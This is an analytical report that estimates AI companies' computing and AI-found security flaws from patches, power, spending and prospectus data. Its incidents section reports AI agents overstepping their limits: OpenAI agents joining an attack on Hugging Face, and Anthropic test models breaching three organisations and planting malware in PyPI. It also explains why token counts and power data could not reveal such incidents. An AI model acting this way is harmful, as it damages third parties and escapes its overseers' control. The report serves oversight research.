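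The partners' total of 129,000 comes from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in June, which would bring membership to roughly 200. The total for all members would then range from 129,000, if those outside the survey found nothing, to about 780,000, if they found as many on average as the 33 did. Five times the reported total would be 645,000, towards the top of this range. That seems optimistic, because most members joined late and the organisations with the most to report may have been the most willing to answer.

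An outsider might see 100 extra security fixes and know nothing else about them. If the process behind them resembled Mozilla's, the fixes would represent about 100 flaws. Anthropic's open-source figures would instead imply 6,000 candidate flaws at November's ratio, or 23,700 at May's.

### How many findings are real flaws

A candidate is only a suspected flaw. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 open-source candidates that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% of these to be real, and 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. By November, reviewers had checked 6,376 findings in all and judged 94.2% of them to be real.

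Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings for review, so the reviewed ones were not a random sample. The November total would contain 6,009 real flaws if every unreviewed candidate were false, and 37,599 if every one were real. Applying the 94.2% rate to all candidates gives about 35,800, but the less serious ones may be false more often. Duplicates would lower all of these figures, because Anthropic's rate counts a duplicate as a true positive. This also explains how the rate could rise while duplicates accumulated, a question VulnCheck had raised.

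The rate also counts bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they are in code that attackers can't normally reach. Maintainers can therefore reject many findings that a security firm would confirm. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and left nine undecided. Confirmations were therefore 24% of his 25 decisions. One carefully maintained project is weak evidence about the average, but it shows how much a validity rate can depend on who is judging.

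Judgements of severity differ in the same way. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings that both it and the maintainers had rated as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms agree with Claude much more often. In a November comparison of 1,868 findings, they gave exactly the same rating 88% of the time. But that comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic had chosen to report or planned to report, and Anthropic favours findings that the firms consider serious. Anthropic also says that maintainers apply rules of their own that Claude cannot see.

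In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but outsiders can't easily tell justified secrecy from exaggeration. The dashboard now gives more detail than it did when he wrote, and more than 600 patches would be hard to explain if most of the confirmed flaws were imaginary. The size of the unreviewed remainder still depends on Anthropic's account. Both Anthropic and VulnCheck have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities.

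### Was it AI, and whose?

Public records seldom show how somebody found a flaw. In April, VulnCheck found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic. Forty credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one named Glasswing. A Glasswing partner that finds a flaw in its own product may credit its own staff or nobody.

A correct credit can still mislead when several people find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 findings whose patches came out before Anthropic reported them. The maintainer may have discovered the flaw alone, or another company's AI may have found it first. In one case, the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. A single patch can therefore reflect two hidden searches, though the public record may credit only one.

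Many fixes leave no public record. A company that runs its software on its own servers can correct a flaw without sending anyone an update. In three weeks, business customers used Anthropic's Claude Security tool to patch over 2,100 flaws, mainly in their own code. The open-source scan had led to 97 patches at that point. Open-source maintainers also ship some fixes without an advisory, so Anthropic uses Claude to look for them and says it is probably missing some. An attacker's search is even less likely to show up in patch records, because the attacker wants the flaw to stay open.

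The same number of repaired flaws can produce different counts of releases, advisories and CVEs, depending on how the fixes are grouped and labelled. Firefox 150 was one release with at least 271 security fixes. Among Anthropic's findings, one advisory for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP covers three flaws, while a single flaw in the FreeBSD operating system has two CVEs.

Statements about other large software makers suggest that the wave goes beyond Firefox. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft expected the number of its new patches to "continue trending larger for some time", which doesn't specify how much larger. Neither statement separates flaws found by AI from those found by assigning more people to the problem, which the publicity around Mythos Preview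 gave companies a reason to do.

The CVE catalogue provides a much larger count but has the same difficulty. According to VulnCheck, it gained 93,450 entries in 2026 up to early November, compared with roughly 48,000 in all of 2025. At its recent growth rate of about a fifth a year, it would have gained around 49,000 by that point. The excess is about 44,000, and the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic are 1% of it.

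AI's contribution could be anywhere in between, because other companies' models also find flaws and many finders do not mention AI. It could also exceed 44,000, because people now use AI to find flaws that they would once have found by hand, and those finds are part of the 49,000. If organisations have changed how they assign CVEs, AI's contribution could instead be smaller, since such a change would add entries without any extra searching.

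The partners' survey suggests that the CVE catalogue covers only part of the activity. Even if every CVE from 2026 described one of their 129,000 flaws, more than 35,000 would have no entry of their own.

### When maintainers set the pace

Patch counts can also stop reflecting how much AI is searching for flaws. Suppose the maintainers of a project can fix 100 flaws a month. They will release 100 fixes a month whether AI finds 500 flaws or 5,000, so the number of patches measures their capacity. If the AI search stopped, the patches would continue until the backlog was gone.

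Anthropic's figures look much like this. Between May and September, the number of candidates rose by 3,134 and the number of patches by 324. Between September and November, candidates rose by 11,813 and patches by only 208. The exact date of the September figures is uncertain, but candidates must have arrived at least five times as fast in the second period. Patches came at three to four a day in both periods. Some of the later finds may still lead to patches, so the comparison would be fairer if made a few months later.

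Maintainers have said openly that they are overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but this average presumably covers only flaws that already had patches. Maintainers had patched only about one report in eight by November, so the average can't apply to the typical report.

Anthropic's own capacity to check findings is the other limit. In June, Garrity calculated that reporting all 23,019 candidates would take about 2.4 years at the pace up to then. Since then the pace has dropped slightly and the backlog has grown. Reports rose by 3,491 between 22 May and 2 November, or about 21 a day, and at that rate the remaining 32,900 candidates would take more than four years. In October, Anthropic launched a free scanner that sends findings straight to maintainers who sign up for it. These findings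 don't have to wait for Anthropic to check them, but the maintainers have to do the checking instead.

Disclosure rules can create a wave of patches even when the search for flaws hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline for high- and critical-severity flaws from 90 days to 30 for reports made from 1 January 2027. Other flaws get 45 days, and the wait after a patch falls to 30 days. Earlier reports keep the old deadlines.

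Suppose Anthropic reports 100 serious flaws every month and publishes each one at its deadline. Flaws reported in November under the old rule and in January under the new one would all become public in February. Those reported in December and February would all become public in March. Publications would double to 200 a month in February and March, then return to 100 in April. An analyst who overlooked the new rule would mistake the increase for a two-month wave of discoveries.

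### From flaws to computing

Even an exact count of the flaws that AI found would not be enough to work out how much computing the searches used. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't include the tokens or machine time behind a finding, and its counts leave out searches that find nothing.

The computing needed per flaw also changes with the model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox over two weeks. Mythos Preview found 271, about twelve times as many. An outsider cannot tell whether the second search used more computing or less without knowing how long each model ran and how much computing it used per hour.

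If each of the 37,966 candidates had cost between $100 and $10,000 in computing, which are illustrative prices, the whole open-source search would have cost between $3.8 million and $380 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Even the higher figure would be less than 4% of that quarter's spending, so a large wave of patches can come from a small part of a company's computing.

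The number of patches also depends on how many flaws are left to find. Suppose a company repeats the same scan each month with the same amount of computing. The first scan finds 200 flaws, the second 40 and the third 8, because the company fixes everything it finds and writes little new code. Patches fall by 96% while the computing stays constant. Part of the Firefox surge may be temporary for this reason, since some of the flaws were 15 to 20 years old and Mozilla can fix each only once.

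Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not seen, called capture-recapture, and it can be applied to flaws. Suppose two finders search the same program independently. The first finds 200 flaws and the second finds 150, of which 30 are on both lists. The second finder caught 30 of the first finder's 200 flaws, or 15%. If it caught 15% of all the flaws in the program, then its 150 finds imply a total of 1,000:

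total flaws = (first finder's flaws × second finder's flaws) ÷ flaws found by both

The two finders know of 320 different flaws between them (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 would remain undiscovered. The overlap is small, and chance alone could easily have made it 19 or 41 instead of 30, which would put the total number of flaws at about 1,580 or 730.

A bigger problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the program has 100 easy flaws and 1,650 hard ones. The first finder finds 50 easy and 150 hard flaws, and the second finds 40 easy and 110 hard ones. If they work independently within each group, they should share about 20 easy flaws and 10 hard ones. The lists again contain 200 and 150 flaws with 30 in common, so the estimate is still 1,000, although the true total is 1,750. AI models trained on similar data may well find the same kinds of flaw, which would make the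 estimate too low.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the finders deliberately search different parts of the program and so find few of the same flaws, or if they describe the same flaw so differently that nobody matches the two reports.

Outsiders can rarely try the method on real AI searches, because they would need two complete lists of flaws for the same software. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says it increasingly sees different finders discover the same flaws, and gives this as a reason for its shorter deadlines. More overlap could mean that fewer flaws remain undiscovered, or that more finders are using similar models. In the example with 1,000 flaws, a third, secret searcher could have found none or all of the 680 flaws missing from both public lists, and those lists would be the same either way.

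## Comparing the signals with each other and with later disclosures

An analyst can use two lists of software flaws to estimate how many flaws remain unfound, but only if the people who made the lists searched independently. The same condition applies when checking a power figure against spending, or spending against a token count. Agreement between two signals strengthens an estimate only to the extent that the signals could have been wrong in different ways.

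### What agreement is worth

Suppose an analyst considers it equally likely that a company has 1 million or 2 million H100e. A power figure then points to 2 million, and figures of this kind are right 80% of the time. The odds of 2 million move from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If a spending figure is just as reliable, has independent errors and also points to 2 million, the odds multiply by 4 again to 16:1, a probability of 94%.

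If someone had derived the spending figure from the power figure, the agreement between the two would leave the probability at 80%. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the spending figure was derived this way. It would then agree with a correct power figure 90% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and with a wrong one 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Agreement therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5, from 4:1 to 6:1, or 86%.

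Copied figures are common in reporting on AI capacity. According to Quartz (2026), an OpenAI memo to investors in April 2026 put the company's own capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. Kim, who reviewed the memo, makes clear in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the 1.4 is OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity. But Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* presents it as a figure Anthropic reported. Anyone who read both accounts could believe that the two competitors had confirmed the same number.

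The 1.9 gigawatt figure also comes from a single source. OpenAI's finance chief published it in January in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), so its repetition in the April memo doesn't confirm it.

### OpenAI's power and OpenAI's bills

Epoch AI made a second estimate of OpenAI's computing, based on spending instead of electricity. From OpenAI's reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025, Epoch worked out how fast the company was spending by the end of 2025, then converted that rate into chips at the rental prices of the time.

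In a simplified version of the calculation, spending grows steadily by a factor of 2.4 a year and reaches an annual rate of $24.4 billion by the end of December. At $1.70 an hour, that would rent 1.64 million H100e, Epoch AI's median, for all 8,760 hours of a year. At $2 an hour, it would rent only 1.39 million.

The estimate from power was 1.74 million, just 6% higher. Some of the errors in the two estimates are clearly independent, since a mistake about rental prices doesn't affect a calculation from watts. But the estimates also share some errors. Both probably leave out the computing that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and comparing them would not reveal that omission.

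| Estimate for the end of 2025 | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From power | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| From cloud spending | 1.64 | 1.14 to 2.41 |
| Combined, if fully independent | 1.70 | 1.36 to 2.13 |

The last row weights each estimate by its precision and assumes lognormal errors. Even if the power and spending estimates are fully independent, adding the spending figure narrows the range only modestly. The top of the interval is 1.75 times the bottom with power alone and 1.57 times with both.

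The spending figure also does little to settle whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling. If it does, the estimate from power falls to about 1.25 million H100e, which is still inside the spending interval. The spending figure is roughly 1.5 to 2 times as likely if the 1.9 gigawatts is IT power alone as it is if cooling is included. That would raise Epoch AI's 90% probability for the IT-power reading to between 93 and 95%, or perhaps less, because the 90% already reflects an expectation about the number of chips.

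The spending and power estimates agree much less closely for the end of 2024. Spending gives 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000) and power gives 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000). The intervals overlap, so Epoch AI considers the results reasonably consistent. But the power estimates imply that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold during 2025, while the spending estimates imply 3.2-fold growth. Epoch AI prefers the power estimates because OpenAI stated its capacity at both year-ends, whereas year-end spending rates have to be inferred from annual totals.

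Evidence from outside OpenAI would be more useful. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting chips from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Companies often disclose such a customer once it reaches 10% of revenue, though Nvidia did not say that this one had. An estimate of 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of the 13 million or more that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, but a share of all chips ever sold can't be compared directly with a share of one year's revenue. The disclosure is consistent with a large total, but it doesn't help decide whether that total is closer to 1.4 or 2 million.

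OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 have also leaked. Ed Zitron reported, and the Financial Times verified, that OpenAI had $34 billion of costs and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The payments to Microsoft are about as large as the reported cloud bill, but the two amounts aren't equivalent because OpenAI also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, and its payments to Microsoft may cover more than computing.

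### Anthropic's power and Anthropic's bills

The two signals give different estimates of Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's. The memo's 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic is 74% of OpenAI's 1.9, but Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent. If both ratios are right, Anthropic had almost 1.8 times as much power per dollar spent as OpenAI.

Epoch AI offers four possible explanations:

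- Anthropic's capacity grew late in the year, so the annual bill understates what it had by December.
- Its computing is cheaper, because many of its chips are Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs instead of Nvidia's.
- Its chips do less computing per watt than OpenAI's.
- Whoever produced the power figure and the spending figure counted different things.

Epoch AI published these figures in September 2026. Anthropic has since filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, which allows a better test of the first figure. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). That is 45% of OpenAI's spending, rather than 42%, if the two companies define the cost in the same way.

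Anthropic's spending did come late in the year. It spent $2.33 billion in the first half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and $4.38 billion in the first nine months, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. It therefore spent $2.95 billion in the last quarter, or 40% of the year's total. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, it spent about $5.5 billion in the last quarter, and Anthropic spent 54% as much.

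| Measure | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Reported cloud spending, 2025 | 42% |
| Spending with the prospectus figure, 2025 | 45% |
| Spending in the last quarter of 2025 | 54% |
| Computing capacity at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's model) | 68% |
| Power at the end of 2025 (OpenAI's memo) | 74% |

Timing explains a good part of the gap, but only if the assumption about OpenAI holds. If OpenAI also spent 40% of its annual total in the last quarter, the ratio returns to 45% and timing explains none of the gap. OpenAI's stated power more than tripled during 2025 while its spending grew 2.4-fold, so its spending may well have been concentrated late in the year too.

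Differences in efficiency explain little. In Epoch AI's model, Amazon's Trainium2 chips provide 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for a mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs. But OpenAI still had many older Nvidia chips, so the companies' averages differ by only 3%, at 865 H100e per megawatt for Anthropic and about 890 for OpenAI. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share of Anthropic's fleet from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate of its computing by only 15%.

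Lower prices would have to explain the rest. To have 68% of OpenAI's computing for 54% of the money, Anthropic must have paid about a fifth less per H100e. If the right spending ratio is 45%, it paid about a third less. Either discount is possible. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a recent TPU costs its owner 44% less per hour than an Nvidia GB200 chip of similar speed, although Anthropic also has to pay the cloud companies' profit margins.

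Adjusting for a known accounting difference would widen the gap. Anthropic pays for the computing when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This use took roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the computing when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models. Removing the equivalent computing from Anthropic's bill, to match OpenAI's practice, would lower the spending ratio.

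The gap could also close if OpenAI compared its own IT power with the total power of Anthropic's sites. At a PUE of 1.4, Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts would include 1 gigawatt of IT power, or 53% of OpenAI's. That nearly matches the last quarter's spending ratio without any difference in price. Epoch AI allows for this by starting its range for Anthropic's power at 1 gigawatt.

### A check from Indiana

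Amazon has built a group of data centres for Anthropic under the name Project Rainier. Epoch AI estimates that the campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips (470,000 H100e) at the end of 2025, with over 600 megawatts of IT power. A site in Mississippi with roughly 200,000 H100e probably serves Anthropic as well. At 754 H100e per megawatt, the two sites would need nearly 890 megawatts.

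If Anthropic had 1 gigawatt in total, the two Amazon sites would leave about 110 megawatts for all its other chips. That looks too little for a company that also rents large numbers of TPUs and Nvidia chips. If it had 1.4 gigawatts, the two sites would account for 63% of its power.

Zitron's reporting allows a loose comparison. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* quotes him as putting Anthropic's AWS bill at $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which is 61% of the $4.38 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in those months. This is close to 63% partly by luck, since the AWS bill also covers Nvidia chips and Rainier was still growing. Still, Amazon's share of the spending fits 1.4 gigawatts better than 1 gigawatt.

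Satellite images and invoices are about as independent as two signals can be, but the memo may not be independent of the images. OpenAI's analysts could have used the same published estimates of Rainier to arrive at 1.4 gigawatts, in which case the two figures would agree even if both were wrong.

Three numbers would resolve most of the disagreement: OpenAI's computing costs by quarter, the IT power available to Anthropic on 31 December 2025, and the mix of chips in Anthropic's fleet. Anthropic's prospectus gives neither of the last two, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that OpenAI has pushed the listing to next year. OpenAI's prospectus should eventually include its quarterly computing costs, which would show how much of the gap comes from timing.

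### Which estimates the prospectus confirmed

Anthropic's filing also makes it possible to mark several earlier estimates against figures for which the company is legally answerable.

| Quantity | Earlier estimate | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion |
| Revenue, first nine months of 2025 | $2.55 billion | About $2.5 billion |
| Annualised revenue, summer 2026 | Over $65 billion at the end of July | $16.96 billion from July to September, or $67.8 billion a year |
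| Share of computing costs spent on serving customers | 40% in 2025 | At most 44% in the first half of 2025 |
| Power at the end of 2025 | 1.4 gigawatts | Not given |

The press reports and the estimates built on them were fairly accurate. The reported computing cost was 7% too low, within the 20% error either way that Epoch AI had allowed for. The $65 billion figure, which came from one unnamed source, is consistent with the third-quarter revenue in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). These figures all concern money, and nobody has yet been able to check an estimate of Anthropic's chips or power in the same way.

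A correct estimate can also go out of date within months. Tom's Hardware calculates from the filing that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. Training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion total. An analyst who still used the 2025 share of 40% would have put the cost of serving customers at $3.6 billion, at least 50% above the true amount.

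Spending has also become a less reliable guide to how many chips a company uses. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing in the third quarter of 2026 through short-term commitments, which the company described as significantly more expensive than multi-year contracts. Its total computing bill for the quarter was $9.9 billion. If the short-term capacity cost twice the contract price, the same computing would have cost $7.4 billion at contract prices, and an analyst who used those prices throughout would overestimate Anthropic's chips by a third.

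### Who gains from a wrong number

Figures can also contain similar errors because the people who publish them have the same motive. A company preparing to sell shares wants its token counts, revenue and capacity all to look large, so a rise in all three is weaker confirmation than three independent signals would normally provide.

| Signal | Audience | Likely bias | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
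| Tokens, users and annualised revenue | Investors and customers | Upwards | Too much activity |
| A company's own gigawatts | Investors | Upwards | Too many chips |
| A rival's gigawatts | Investors | Downwards | Too few chips |
| Energy per request | The public and regulators | Downwards | Too little electricity, or too many requests |
| Flaws found by a company's AI | Customers and governments | Upwards | Too much searching |
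| Incidents | The public and regulators | Downwards and late | Too few failures |

If a company publishes a flatteringly low figure for energy per request, multiplying it by the number of requests underestimates electricity use, and dividing a known electricity total by it overestimates the number of requests.

The biases usually come from the choice of definition rather than from false statements. Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for Claude on other companies' platforms as its own revenue. OpenAI estimated that using OpenAI's accounting rules would have reduced Anthropic's $30 billion annualised revenue in early 2026 by $8 billion. Both methods can be legitimate, but each company prefers the comparison that favours it. Discrepancies can also arise without a motive, as in Glasswing's case, where two of Anthropic's own records gave conflicting numbers of fixes.

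Knowing the direction of a bias can make a suspect figure more useful. OpenAI wrote its memo to persuade investors that Anthropic was short of computing, while both companies were preparing to go public, so it had reason to choose a low estimate for Anthropic. If that motive skewed the 1.4-gigawatt estimate, the true figure is higher and the disagreement with spending is larger. An honest mistake about cooling could still have made the estimate too high.

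Two figures with opposite biases can give upper and lower limits on the true value. Suppose a company tells investors that it has 2 gigawatts of capacity and tells an environmental regulator that it drew an average of 1.2 gigawatts. If, as expected, it overstated the first figure and understated the second, its average draw lies between them. Two figures given to investors would not provide a lower limit, because both are likely to be overstated.

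The timing of disclosures is harder to judge. When Anthropic's prospectus appeared on 26 October without third-quarter results, some people accused the company of hiding them. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this unlikely, because 26 days after the end of the quarter was too soon to have full statements ready, and he expected the results in the next amendment. They arrived a week later and showed an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit in the previous quarter. The delay was probably routine, but an outsider who read only the first version would have had a better impression of the business than the full record supported.

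### The incidents of 2026

The signals discussed so far concern how much computing happens. Several incidents in 2026 test whether the same signals could also have revealed what AI systems were doing.

| Incident | When it happened | Scale | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | 11–13 July | About 1,200 OpenAI agents in contact with each other, about 700 of which joined the attack | The attack on 16 July, the number of agents on 26 August |
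| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | From April | Three organisations, with malicious software running on 15 systems | 30 July |

The number of agents comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. The public learned of the attack within three days because the victim announced it, but did not learn its scale for another six weeks. Although OpenAI had the fullest records of anyone, it did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its technical report.

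Anthropic's cases took longer to disclose. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April, so the delay was up to four months. One of the models was internal, so counts of customers or their tokens would not have included it.

Token counts could not have revealed the July attack. A highly active agent produces 5 million output tokens a day, according to Bollinger and colleagues. If each of the 1,200 agents worked at that pace and reread earlier text as heavily as the typical GitHub Copilot request does, together they would have processed about 1.7 trillion tokens a day, or 5 trillion over three days. Google rounds its monthly total to the nearest 100 trillion, so a similar incident there would be too small to detect.

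Electricity data would have been no better at revealing the attack. At the 4.9 watt-hours estimated for that Copilot request, the agents would have drawn about 5 megawatts, or about a quarter of 1% of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even a live meter on every building would have shown nothing unusual, because chips running an attack draw power like chips running anything else.

Patches are also an unlikely trace, since a company that repairs its own servers has no update to send out. Anthropic's tests did leave a public trace, because one model placed malicious software in PyPI, a public library of Python code, where a security researcher could have found it. The researcher would not necessarily have been able to tell that an AI had written it, or whose AI it was.

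The June access to an Australian Medicare portal would have been equally hard to infer from these signals. Opening a web portal takes very little computing, and the evidence stays in the logs of the portal's operator and the operator of the software that visited it.

These cases became public because a victim spoke out or a company disclosed its own failures. An incident would appear in neither row of the table if no victim noticed it and the company did not look for it or did not disclose it. The known incidents are therefore a minimum, and the count for recent months is the least complete.

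### Who already has the records

Cloud companies already hold much of the information that outsiders try to infer. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) report that these companies have, at a minimum, billing information on the customers who rent their chips and can obtain basic technical data on how those customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to develop ways to tell whether a job is large-scale training or ordinary running of a model, and to measure how much computing it took.

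Amazon and Google could therefore settle much of the disagreement over Anthropic's capacity from their own records, but they could not have used those records to recognise the July attack. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot verify finer details, such as whether a customer ran a particular test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

Outsiders mostly cannot see the logs that would show what AI systems do. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of trace and rate how feasible each is for outsiders to collect. They give only one a low rating, the kind that covers unexpected connections from an AI system to outside machines, or copies of the system spreading across infrastructure. They raise that rating to high if a regulator has access.

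Their paper appeared on 23 June 2026, less than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and stated that no real loss-of-control incident had been confirmed. It also points out that the companies able to see the relevant traces are not the organisations that monitor AI for safety. The July attack suggests a further difficulty, since OpenAI could see the traces and also monitored AI for safety, but still needed a week.

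Legal duties to report cover only some of this activity. In the United States, a 2023 executive order would have made cloud companies tell the government when foreign customers trained large models with dangerous potential. The draft rule would have required the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) notes that the next administration revoked the order, and that the governor of California vetoed a 2024 bill with a computing threshold.

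The EU's AI Act does use such a threshold, placing stricter duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and keep records of the computing and energy used in training, which the office can request. These duties apply to individual models, so they do not produce a total for all the computing a company does, and the public has no general right to see the records.

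California has since passed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that harmed nobody physically might not qualify. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

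Outside auditors routinely check only financial figures. US securities law requires a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, which is why the public now knows Anthropic's 2025 computing costs to three significant figures. The law does not require companies to disclose gigawatt figures. Anthropic has also voluntarily promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

### Privacy and trade secrets

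Customers have good reasons to object to cloud companies or governments looking inside their work. The large cloud companies sell encryption for which only the customer holds the key, and "confidential computing", which hides data from the cloud operator even while a program is using it. Lu argues that a US law forcing these companies to open such data could be an unconstitutional search. Forcing them to build tools to break their own encryption could also violate the First Amendment, on the theory that writing code is speech.

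Lu distinguishes content from totals. Courts give less protection to information that a customer has already shared with a business, which may include how much computing the customer used. A duty to report objective quantities, such as processing power or the length of a training run, would probably survive a court challenge. The draft federal rule went further because it required a judgement about what a model could do, and a provider might have to inspect the customer's data to make it. No court has ruled on such a scheme, and Lu's article is one lawyer's reading of older cases about other technologies.

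If she is right, regulators could lawfully learn capacity and volume without settling the harder constitutional question. They still could not learn about conduct without the customer's consent, a warrant or new technology. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing can eventually let customers prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest, but it currently does more to prevent providers from seeing that work.

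Trade secrets are the stronger objection to publishing totals. Competitors can use a capacity figure, as OpenAI did in its memo to persuade investors that Anthropic would fall behind. Suppliers could use one too, since a company known to be short of chips is in a poor position to bargain over price. Anthropic's prospectus weakens the objection somewhat, because the company gave competitors a lot of information by disclosing its main suppliers and the approximate size of its contracts with them. But it did not disclose its mix of chips or amount of power.

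The confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend would address most of this concern. It would be less useful to people who can't see the reports, and the EU's data-centre database shows how incomplete a confidential register can be.
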